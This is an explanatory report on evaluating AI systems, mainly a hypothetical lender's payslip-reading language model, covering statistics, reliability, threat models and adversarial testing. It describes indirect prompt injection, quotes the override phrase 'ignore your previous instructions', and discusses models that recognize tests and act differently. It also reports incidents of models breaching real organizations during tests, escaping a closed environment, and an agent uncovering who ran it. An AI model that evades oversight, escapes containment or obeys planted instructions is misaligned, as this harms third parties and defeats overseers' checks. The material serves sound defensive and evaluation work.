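The reader has met one of its two requirements, so the staff cannot yet call it valid for the use they wrote down. They could narrow the use to printed payslips and send the handwritten ones to a clerk, or they could test more handwritten payslips. If they tested 1,500 and again got 88%, the interval would run from 86.4% to 89.6%, and they would know the reader falls short.

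The claim about all payslips also depends on the share that are handwritten, which was only 5% in the sample. If the lender starts advertising to restaurant workers and that share rises to 20%, overall accuracy falls to about 94.7%, below the threshold, even though the reader is as accurate as before on each type of payslip.

The calculation assumes that the payslips are independent. If 600 of them came from one supermarket chain, a single confusing layout could cause hundreds of errors, and the interval would be too narrow.

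NIST demonstrated a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often produced narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it required more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The lender's clerks may be just as poor at guessing which payslips the reader will get wrong, which is a good reason to draw the sample at random.

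No statistical method can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. The interval also does not cover every kind of variation. For example, it leaves out differences in the payslip reader's answers when it processes the same payslip twice, which are a matter of reliability.

### The Epic sepsis model

External validity, whether a result carries over to the place of use, is hard to judge from the developer's own data. A well-known example is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so the model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic sells the electronic records software that many US hospitals use. According to Healthcare Innovation, it developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the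 model.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of the hospitalized patients and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

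Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had thus learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those federal health agencies use and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but what Epic measured was less useful to a hospital that wanted an early warning.

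Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. Epic is right, but a higher threshold can only increase the number of missed cases, which was already large. It also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because that measure covers every possible threshold.

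Later tests mostly agreed with the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled data from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54, which is little better than chance, to 0.72, which is still below the bottom of Epic's range.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own historical data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another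 at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Even with the right threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

The study is also somewhat circular, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, because its definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates in the study did not change significantly after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

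Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital system, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. They then compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis, which gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that read only the highest figure could not tell how much of it was due to the choice of definition.

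As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version, and that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

The lender is in the same position as a hospital that buys Epic's model. Its supplier may have obtained excellent results with instructions it spent weeks refining, so the lender has to test the reader on its own payslips and with the instructions it will actually use. Similarly, under NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, organizations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on generic tests, according to ANSI (2026), the US standards institute.

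### Subgroups, exclusions and testers

A system can score well overall but poorly in the group where most cases occur. In the Massachusetts study, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and it is fairly easy to rank a seriously ill patient above someone well enough to leave.

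The lender should choose its subgroups before the test, as it did with handwritten payslips. If the staff look at 20 groups afterwards, chance alone will probably make one of them look unusually good or bad. The staff should also report the size of each group.

Exclusions deserve the same attention. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUROC does not reflect these patients, whom the model could not help. The lender's known limits include a similar gap, because the input filter blocks damaged files before they reach the reader. An applicant with a cracked phone camera may therefore not be counted in the 96%. The staff should report how many uploads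 the filter blocked and how many of those were genuine payslips.

Developers have more to gain from a good result than outside testers do, but their figures are not always inflated. Patel and colleagues also examined Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate, and the pooled result from outside tests was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, Epic's figures were higher than the outside ones. Someone reading a validation report cannot know in advance whether its figures are inflated. The lender's risk team is independent of the people who set up the payslip reader, but it still works for a company that wants the project to succeed. An auditor could ask for a random sample of 200 test payslips and rescore them.

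### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. If a model has seen the questions during training, which evaluators call contamination, its score partly measures memory. This can happen without any intent to cheat and without exact copies, because closely related material can also give away part of an answer. Bean and colleagues point out that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into the training data.

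One remedy is to keep the questions or answers private, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests. NIST has gone further by starting a program that lets developers have their models tested on unseen data in a closed environment, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in August in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The program's first tests cover models that analyze images.

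Benchmark authors can also write new questions regularly, or put a unique string of characters in their files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. The string works only if developers search for it.

A model with internet access can find the answers during the test. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations therefore treats internet access as an especially consequential decision.

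Keeping benchmark questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. The international guidance advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which private benchmarks make difficult. A reasonable compromise is to let a trusted auditor see the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

The lender cannot inspect its supplier's training data, but its own payslips are not on the internet. They could still leak if the staff sent them to the supplier during a trial and the supplier trained the next version on them. The contract should forbid such training. The staff can also compare accuracy on the old test set and on payslips that employers issued after the supplier finished training the model. If accuracy is 96% on the old set and 90% on equally legible new payslips, contamination is a plausible explanation, though a change in payslip layouts could also explain the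 drop.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a model that was not trained on the test questions may be able to detect that it is being tested, because test cases are often tidier or more contrived than real ones. Developers have seen language models write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results do not show how it behaves in ordinary use, however large the sample.

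Whether a language model can recognize a test matters more for some claims than for others. Recognizing one is unlikely to change how the model reads a payslip, but it could change whether the model obeys instructions hidden there. If every test document comes from "Test Company Ltd" and contains the words "ignore your previous instructions", the model may recognize the test and refuse, then obey a subtler instruction from a real applicant.

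Developers can make test cases look like real ones and search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. Finding none is weak evidence that it didn't, since a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Developers can also vary the cues that might reveal a test, for instance by running the same case with a realistic employer's name and with an obviously fake one. A difference in behavior would show that the cue matters.

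A silent trial like the one in Massachusetts may be a more reliable method for the lender, although the sepsis model there was a much simpler program that could not have recognized a test. For a month, version 2.4 could read every real upload while clerks continued to enter the figures that the scoring model uses. The reader would get the same documents and instructions as in normal operation, so nothing in its input would mark the trial as a test. Because few applicants try an attack, the trial would include few of them, and the staff would still need realistic test cases for attacks.

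## How much testing shows that a system is reliable?

In the invented lender's test, the payslip reader processed each of 2,000 payslips once and got 96% of them right. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so very different patterns of error could produce that same average.

Suppose the staff run every payslip through the software five times. If each run has an independent 4% chance of an error, the software gets all five runs right on 81.5% of the payslips (0.96⁵). If the same 4% of payslips fail every time, it gets all five right on 96%. The average accuracy is 96% in both cases.

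Random errors and repeated errors need different remedies. The lender can reduce random errors by having the software read every payslip three times and using the answer that comes up at least twice, which leaves errors on at most about 0.5% of payslips. This doesn't help with a payslip that the software misreads the same way every time, even if the applicant uploads it again. But repeated errors are easier to study, so staff can work out what those payslips have in common and send that type to a clerk.

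### What to record

A report on reliability therefore needs more detail than an accuracy score. The lender's could include the following:

| Item | What the lender's staff record |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Five readings of each payslip, with the result of every reading |
| Reworded inputs | Results with several wordings of the instructions, and with a scan and a photograph of the same payslip |
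| Settings | The full instructions, the image resolution, how much the model reasons before answering, and how much randomness it uses |
| Versions | The version numbers of the language model, the input filter and the program that scores the answers |
| Missing answers | Separate counts of time-outs, refusals and payslips sent to a clerk |

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Zhao recommends giving the scoring procedure its own version number, because a stricter scorer changes the measured reliability even if the system stays the same.

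Researchers disagree about how to count missing answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as a success when a system notices that it cannot support an answer and passes the case to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counts every refusal as a failure because its questions are harmless and easy. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. A payslip sent to a clerk counts against a claim that the software can handle 95% of uploads unaided, but not against the claim that the income figures are correct.

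### How consistent current models are

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their benchmark to measure consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a group's four questions four times.

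The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups. The table gives the figures for four of the 18 models.

| Model | One question, one run | One question, four runs all correct | Four variants, four runs each, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
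| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Most of the drop comes from the variants. Repeating the same question lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points, while requiring it to get all four variants right lowered it by another five. This is partly because four questions give a model more chances to make a mistake than one. The 86% therefore does not mean that the best models get 14% of easy questions wrong.

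Both error patterns in the payslip example occur in practice. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group of four variants, it usually got only one of them wrong. So a model that answers one version of a question correctly may still get a similar version wrong.

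A report should also include the settings, because they can change the results. When Kelly and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning Gemini 4 Carbon did from low to high, its consistency score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, so a lender whose software reads photographs should not expect more reasoning to solve the problem.

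The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the benchmark does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people would do better. On the original questions, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

### Agents

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a database, and an error at any step can spoil the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings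 of each instruction and, in separate runs, made their tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from skill by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covered resistance to disturbances and whether an agent's confidence matched its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task.

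This evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and developers have since released newer models. The researchers argue more generally that the reliability required of an agent should depend on how much it does without supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

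### The rule of three

Some failures are so serious that the lender wants to see none at all. Suppose that none of the payslip reader's 80 errors was a misplaced decimal point. The observed rate is 0 in 2,000, but the true rate could still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made the same point to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and recommended a simple formula for the highest plausible rate. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it takes only a few steps to derive:

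- If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would be even less likely.
- Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Therefore *p* is about 3/*n*.

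The lender can claim a failure rate below 1% after 300 trials without a failure, but it needs about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. Its 2,000 payslips give an upper bound of 0.15%, which would still allow up to six misplaced decimal points a month across 4,000 applications. Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support a claim of "below 1%" but much too small for "below 0.1%".

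Each failure raises the number of trials the lender needs to support "below 1%", from 299 with no failures to 473 with one and 628 with two. The lender should also choose the number of trials in advance. If the staff plan 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only when they see a failure, the chance of passing software that fails 1% of the time rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

A report that gives only a percentage leaves out information needed to judge reliability. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate of 0%, reported without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures, since 0.4% also rounds to zero.

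The upper bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. If the lender plans for six misplaced decimal points a month, it is planning for close to the worst case, and the real number may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that deliberately cautious figures can cause problems in later calculations. It recommends combining the test results with existing knowledge of the failure and using the whole range of plausible rates. This makes better use of the evidence, but an auditor then has to check the prior knowledge as well as the test.

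Random testing soon becomes impractical for very rare failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. To find a method that needs fewer runs, they created some 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems, changing the names and numbers, and tested three small models on them. The failures followed patterns. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by one model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred in versions containing the fraction 2/7.

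Kim and colleagues therefore tested failure-prone versions more often, then weighted the results to correct for this. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. It also revealed differences that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The lender could try the method with artificial payslips if it knows how common each type is among real uploads. The researchers didn't have to find this out because every version in their experiment was equally likely.

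### Matching the trials to the conditions of use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use, so it doesn't hold against an attacker, who picks the inputs deliberately. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each case to be as likely to occur in the test as in real operation. Engineers call the list of cases and their frequencies an operational profile.

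A collection of difficult cases is useful for finding faults but does not meet this requirement. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of repaired faults is weak evidence of reliability unless the report also gives each fault's failure rate.

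Test results can also easily fail to be independent. If the staff run 60 payslips through the reader five times each, they have 300 results. But if errors depend mainly on the payslip, they have only about 60 independent trials, and finding no errors supports an error rate below 5%, not below 1%. Running all the tests on one quiet afternoon has a similar effect, because every reading shares the same servers and light traffic, and the payslip reader might still stall at the end of the month.

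Zhao gives an example of a claim that takes these conditions into account, for a customer-support system where the unit is one conversation about a billing dispute. The company accepts a particular version only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%, for a specified group of customers and a limited period. By the rule of three, that would take about 120 conversations without a serious failure. The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao says the full method behind the example still needs validation.

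### After release

A test before release can use only existing payslips, but reliability concerns how the system will perform later. Using a larger sample does not solve this problem. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring to check whether the original results still hold.

Input drift is a change in what people submit, such as a rise in the share of handwritten payslips. The lender can detect it quickly by counting handwritten payslips and unfamiliar layouts every week, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. Drift in outcomes is harder to notice. In a recession, applicants with the same income and job as last year's may default more often. Their applications look the same as before, so the lender can learn only from repayment records that the scoring model's estimates of default risk have become too low.

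Pan and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often a system declines to answer and how often people override it. The organization must decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. Suppose clerks check 200 randomly chosen payslips each week. At the normal error rate of 4%, they will find eight errors on average, but the weekly number will vary by chance.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms when the error rate is still 4% | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate doubles to 8% |
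|---|---|---|
| 14 or more errors | About one week in 32 | 74% |
| 17 or more errors | About one week in 320 | 43% |

With the higher threshold, the lender would take about a week longer on average to notice that the error rate had doubled, and would misread roughly 35 extra payslips in that time. With the lower one, staff would investigate a false alarm every seven or eight months. Pan and colleagues advise basing the choice on the consequences of false alarms and late detection. The lower threshold seems better here, since a false alarm takes only some staff time.

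Monitoring records also need careful statistical analysis. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. They divided the monthly counts by the miles driven, because a company that drives more will have more such events even if its cars are equally reliable. A simple analysis suggested that Waymo's cars improved slightly over time. But the counts varied more from month to month than that analysis assumed, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

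Monitoring can be better evidence than a test because it covers real documents in their real proportions. This is largely true for the payslip reader, since a clerk can determine the right answer immediately and weekly checks would cover more than 10,000 payslips a year. The lender still needs a test before release, or its first applicants bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. It also needs the random checks because complaints are a biased sample. Applicants have a reason to object if the software understates their income, but not if it overstates it.

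The reply is much weaker for the scoring model, which predicts default within twelve months. The lender has to wait a year for the full outcome of a loan, and by then it may have replaced the model. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning, but some borrowers who miss one will recover and others will default later. The lender does not learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If the model began to reject many reliable people, the repayment records of the remaining borrowers could look as good as ever. The lender could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would lose money on some of them and leave them with debts they cannot repay.

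## What should a threat model contain, and which tests must support it?

Random samples and monitoring show how a system handles ordinary users, whose mistakes don't depend on how the software works. An attacker studies the software to find an input that makes it fail. The threat model covers such attackers.

### Building the lender's threat model

The invented lender's staff start with the assets, or things worth protecting. These include the scoring model, the money the lender pays out, the income figure behind each decision and the personal data on the payslips. The service is also an asset, because the lender can't make loans while it is down.

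Then they draw the data flows. An applicant's file passes through the input filter to the language model, which runs on the supplier's servers. The language model sends the income figure back to the scoring model, and the reason generator's output goes to the applicant. Some flows are much slower and easy to forget. Repayment records become training data for the next scoring model, and the supplier sends a new version of the language model every few months.

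A trust boundary is a point where data from people or software outside the lender's control enters a part of the system that relies on it. The upload page is one, and another lies between the language model and the scoring model, although both models belong to the lender's system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Text on a payslip can therefore act as a command, so the lender should trust the language model's output no more than the uploaded document it has read.

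For each attacker, the staff record what access they have, what they know about the system and how often they can try. An applicant can upload files and see the decision, but can't see the income figure. Someone who sells altered payslips online has the same access but can try many more times, at least once for each customer.

The staff can now write a row for each route of attack.

| Attacker | Route | Defense | Test the row needs |
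|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, or a seller of altered payslips | Instructions hidden in a payslip make the language model report a false income | Input filter; comparison with a bank statement | Testers try to get a false income through |
| Applicant | Changes the pay on an image of a genuine payslip | Comparison with a bank statement | Staff mix forged payslips with real ones |
| Fraud ring | Repays many small loans in invented names, so that the next scoring model learns to trust similar applicants | Limit on how much a group of related loans counts in training | Staff retrain a copy of the model with planted records |
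| Competitor | Sends in thousands of made-up applications and copies the scoring model from the decisions | Identity checks; limit on applications | Testers try to build a copy within the limit |
| Someone at the supplier | Alters the language model | Checks on every new version | Staff run the checks on a deliberately altered model |
| Extortionist | Floods the upload page with files | Limit on uploads | Staff simulate a flood |

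Every row also needs an owner and a statement of the remaining risk, which is what could still go wrong when the defenses work as intended. The owner should be a named person with the authority to spend money on a defense or to stop the system. If the owner is listed only as "security team", no specific person has accepted the risk.

### One row in full

The lender's complete entry for hidden instructions might look like this:

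| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The income figure that the scoring model uses |
| Attacker and access | An applicant or a seller of altered payslips. Can upload files and see the decision. Does not know how the filter works |
| Route | White text on a payslip tells the language model to report double the pay. The false figure raises the credit score |
| Defenses | The filter blocks files with suspicious text. The language model can return only an employer, a date and an amount. An ordinary program compares the amount with the applicant's bank statement |
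| Assumptions | The filter and the language model see the same image. The supplier does not change the model without notice. The bank statement is genuine |
| Prepared attacks | 1,000 payslips with hidden instructions. The filter blocked 985. The language model reported a false income for 2 of the other 15 |
| Attacks by testers | Ten campaigns of up to 50 uploads each. In seven, a false income got past the filter and the language model. The comparison caught six of these |
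| Remaining risk | An applicant who also forges the bank statement, as the testers did in the seventh case |
| Owner and decision | Head of fraud. For loans above $5,000, the lender now gets the statement directly from the bank |
| Review | In four months, or on any new version of the filter or language model |

Vassilev and colleagues would call this indirect prompt injection, because a third party puts malicious instructions in something the language model will read. In a direct attack, the model's user types them. Here the lender is the user, and the applicant is the third party who controls the document.

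The defenses include more than a filter because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, current defenses do not fully protect against every technique. Designers can therefore assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what a compromised model can do. The lender's language model cannot send email or open other applicants' files, so a hidden instruction cannot make it leak their data. This restriction does not protect the income figure, because the model has to be able to report an income. Only a check against another source can protect the figure, and that check fails if the attacker also controls the other source.

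### Using NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

The lender's staff could easily overlook a route, so they should compare their rows with a published list of attacks. The best-known is the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For systems that predict, such as the scoring model, they distinguish attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, in which someone gets a model to help with something its developer prohibits. They also cover supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a model before a customer receives it.

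Four of the lender's six rows have a counterpart in the taxonomy: indirect prompt injection, data poisoning (the fraud ring), model extraction (the competitor) and model poisoning (the supplier). The lender can also use the taxonomy to find a missing row. Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden instructions that give a model a long, pointless task before it answers. An applicant has no reason to do this, but an extortionist might, and the lender's limit on the number of uploads would not stop a few files that each tie up the language model for an hour.

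Each attack has a code, which makes it easier to compare threat models from different organizations. A threat model should give the attack's name as well as its code, because NIST's publication record has listed an error on the first page of the code index since June 2025.

MITRE ATLAS is a similar resource from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how hackers operate, it groups techniques by the attacker's tactical goal. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) used ATLAS to organize threats to the files that make up a language model, including poisoned training data, altered weights and code that runs when someone loads the model. They found that such lists seldom come with evidence an auditor could check, and their AI Risk Scanning framework attaches a test to each threat.

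NIST's taxonomy does not include two rows from the lender's threat model, the edited payslip and the ordinary flood of files. Neither attack requires knowledge of machine learning. If someone changes 2,000 to 4,000 on a payslip image, the language model reads the altered figure correctly, and the lender still loses money. This may well be the most common attack, because it requires only image-editing software. Vassilev and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and they advise addressing adversarial machine learning together with ordinary cybersecurity.

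A list of single attacks also makes it easy to miss combinations of them. The lender's testers got a loan by combining a hidden instruction with a forged bank statement. Staff checking a list line by line could have judged each of these attacks to be under control. Someone who knows the business, such as a fraud investigator, is more likely to think of combining them.

### What a threat model proves

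A threat model defines the scope of a security claim. "The payslip reader is secure" is too broad to test, but the lender's row supports a narrower claim about an applicant who has 50 uploads and does not know how the filter works. An auditor can see that this claim does not cover a former employee who knows how the filter works.

The document also shows which threats the staff had considered by a certain date, so an auditor can spot omissions and ask, for example, why no row mentions the supplier. But it does not show that any defense works. Before the tests, the lender had no basis for estimating what share of hidden instructions the filter stopped.

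The assumptions need their own evidence, because a defense can pass every test and still fail if an assumption is false. Suppose the filter examines a reduced copy of each image to save time, while the language model gets the full-size original. Small text could then be illegible to the filter but clear to the language model. Staff can check this by saving the files that reach each component and comparing them.

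### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in 2026 that it had wrongly assumed its models had no internet access during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, the models did have access, and some of them broke into real organizations' systems.

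Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, added a fourth. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff had come across a set of transcripts that the first search missed and that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

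Two assumptions were thus false: that the test environment was offline, and that the first search covered every run with internet access. Telling Claude it was offline was no evidence that the environment was. A direct test would have been easy, for instance trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment and recording the result. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever the configuration changed.

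A connection test would not have been enough in another case from the same month. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. That environment could have passed a connection test shortly before the models escaped, because the test shows only that no route is open. Containing a capable model also requires that it cannot create a route, and testers have to try to break out to check this.

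An isolated test environment can also reveal information about who is running the test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. The agent also reconstructed part of the history of the institute's research. An assumption such as "the test environment is isolated" should therefore specify whether that means isolated from the internet, from other machines on the network, or from information about who is running the test.

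The lender makes similar assumptions about its supplier. If the threat model states that the supplier deletes payslips after reading them, the contract shows only that the supplier promised to do so. Confirming the deletion would take something like a dated inspection of the supplier's storage by an outside auditor.

### Attackers who adapt

The two attack tests in the lender's row gave very different results. Of 1,000 prepared payslips, 0.2% produced a false income. If the testers' uploads had each had the same chance, a campaign of 50 would have succeeded about 10% of the time (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). The testers succeeded in seven campaigns out of ten because they learned from each rejection and changed the next payslip.

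Suppose the staff now improve the filter until it blocks all 1,000 prepared payslips. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but it does not apply here, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and because the staff fitted the filter to these same payslips.

Even with a new and truly random collection, the rule of three would give an upper limit only on the average failure rate over a known mix of inputs, whereas security depends on the worst input that someone can find. If one in 10,000 ways of writing a hidden instruction defeats the filter, a random test of 1,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. But a seller of altered payslips needs to find only one that works and can then use it for every customer, with a success rate close to 100%.

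Defenses for AI systems have the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defenses often look very powerful but soon prove weak against attacks their inventors had not foreseen. They recommend that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it, but note that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous than they should be. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests) even in the best-defended systems.

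Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, some inputs can trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not establish how hard such an input is to find, which is what matters to the lender.

A fixed collection of attacks is still useful, particularly when a system fails it. Vassilev and colleagues mention a study in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the confidential instructions that developers had given to certain language models. Those queries were enough to show, without an adaptive attacker, that the models protected their instructions poorly. Fixed attacks also take little effort and are repeatable, so the lender can run them on every new version to check whether an old weakness has returned.

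The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on the testers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck would find. A report should therefore record the testers' access, what they knew about the defenses, their time and tools, and the number of separate campaigns. Even if ten independent campaigns all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 26%, and that bound would apply only to testers with the same skills and resources. Resources matter for AI attackers too. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

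Testing can be worth the lender's money even though no amount of it rules out a successful attack, because most attackers give up when an attack costs more than it is worth. Vassilev and colleagues argue on this basis that testing closes off many routes and can push the effort beyond what attackers are willing or able to spend. The head of fraud can accept a beatable filter if beating it costs more than a fraudulent loan brings in. That argument needs an estimate of the attacker's costs, and AI can lower those costs quickly.

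### Evidence of resilience

A security test shows whether an attack succeeds. Resilience concerns what happens afterward, or after an accident that has the same effect, and the way to get evidence is to cause the problem deliberately and time the response. The lender might record its drills like this:

| Claim | Drill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the input filter stops, no unchecked file reaches the language model | Staff switch off the filter without warning | Every upload went to a clerk |
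| Staff notice a faulty payslip reader within a working day | On a copy of the live uploads, an altered reader adds 20% to every income | Noticed after 6 hours |
| Clerks can take over within 30 minutes | Same drill | 20 minutes |
| Staff can restore the previous version within 4 hours | Staff go back from version 2.4 to 2.3 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Staff can identify every affected application | Staff compile a list from the logs | 143 of 150 found |

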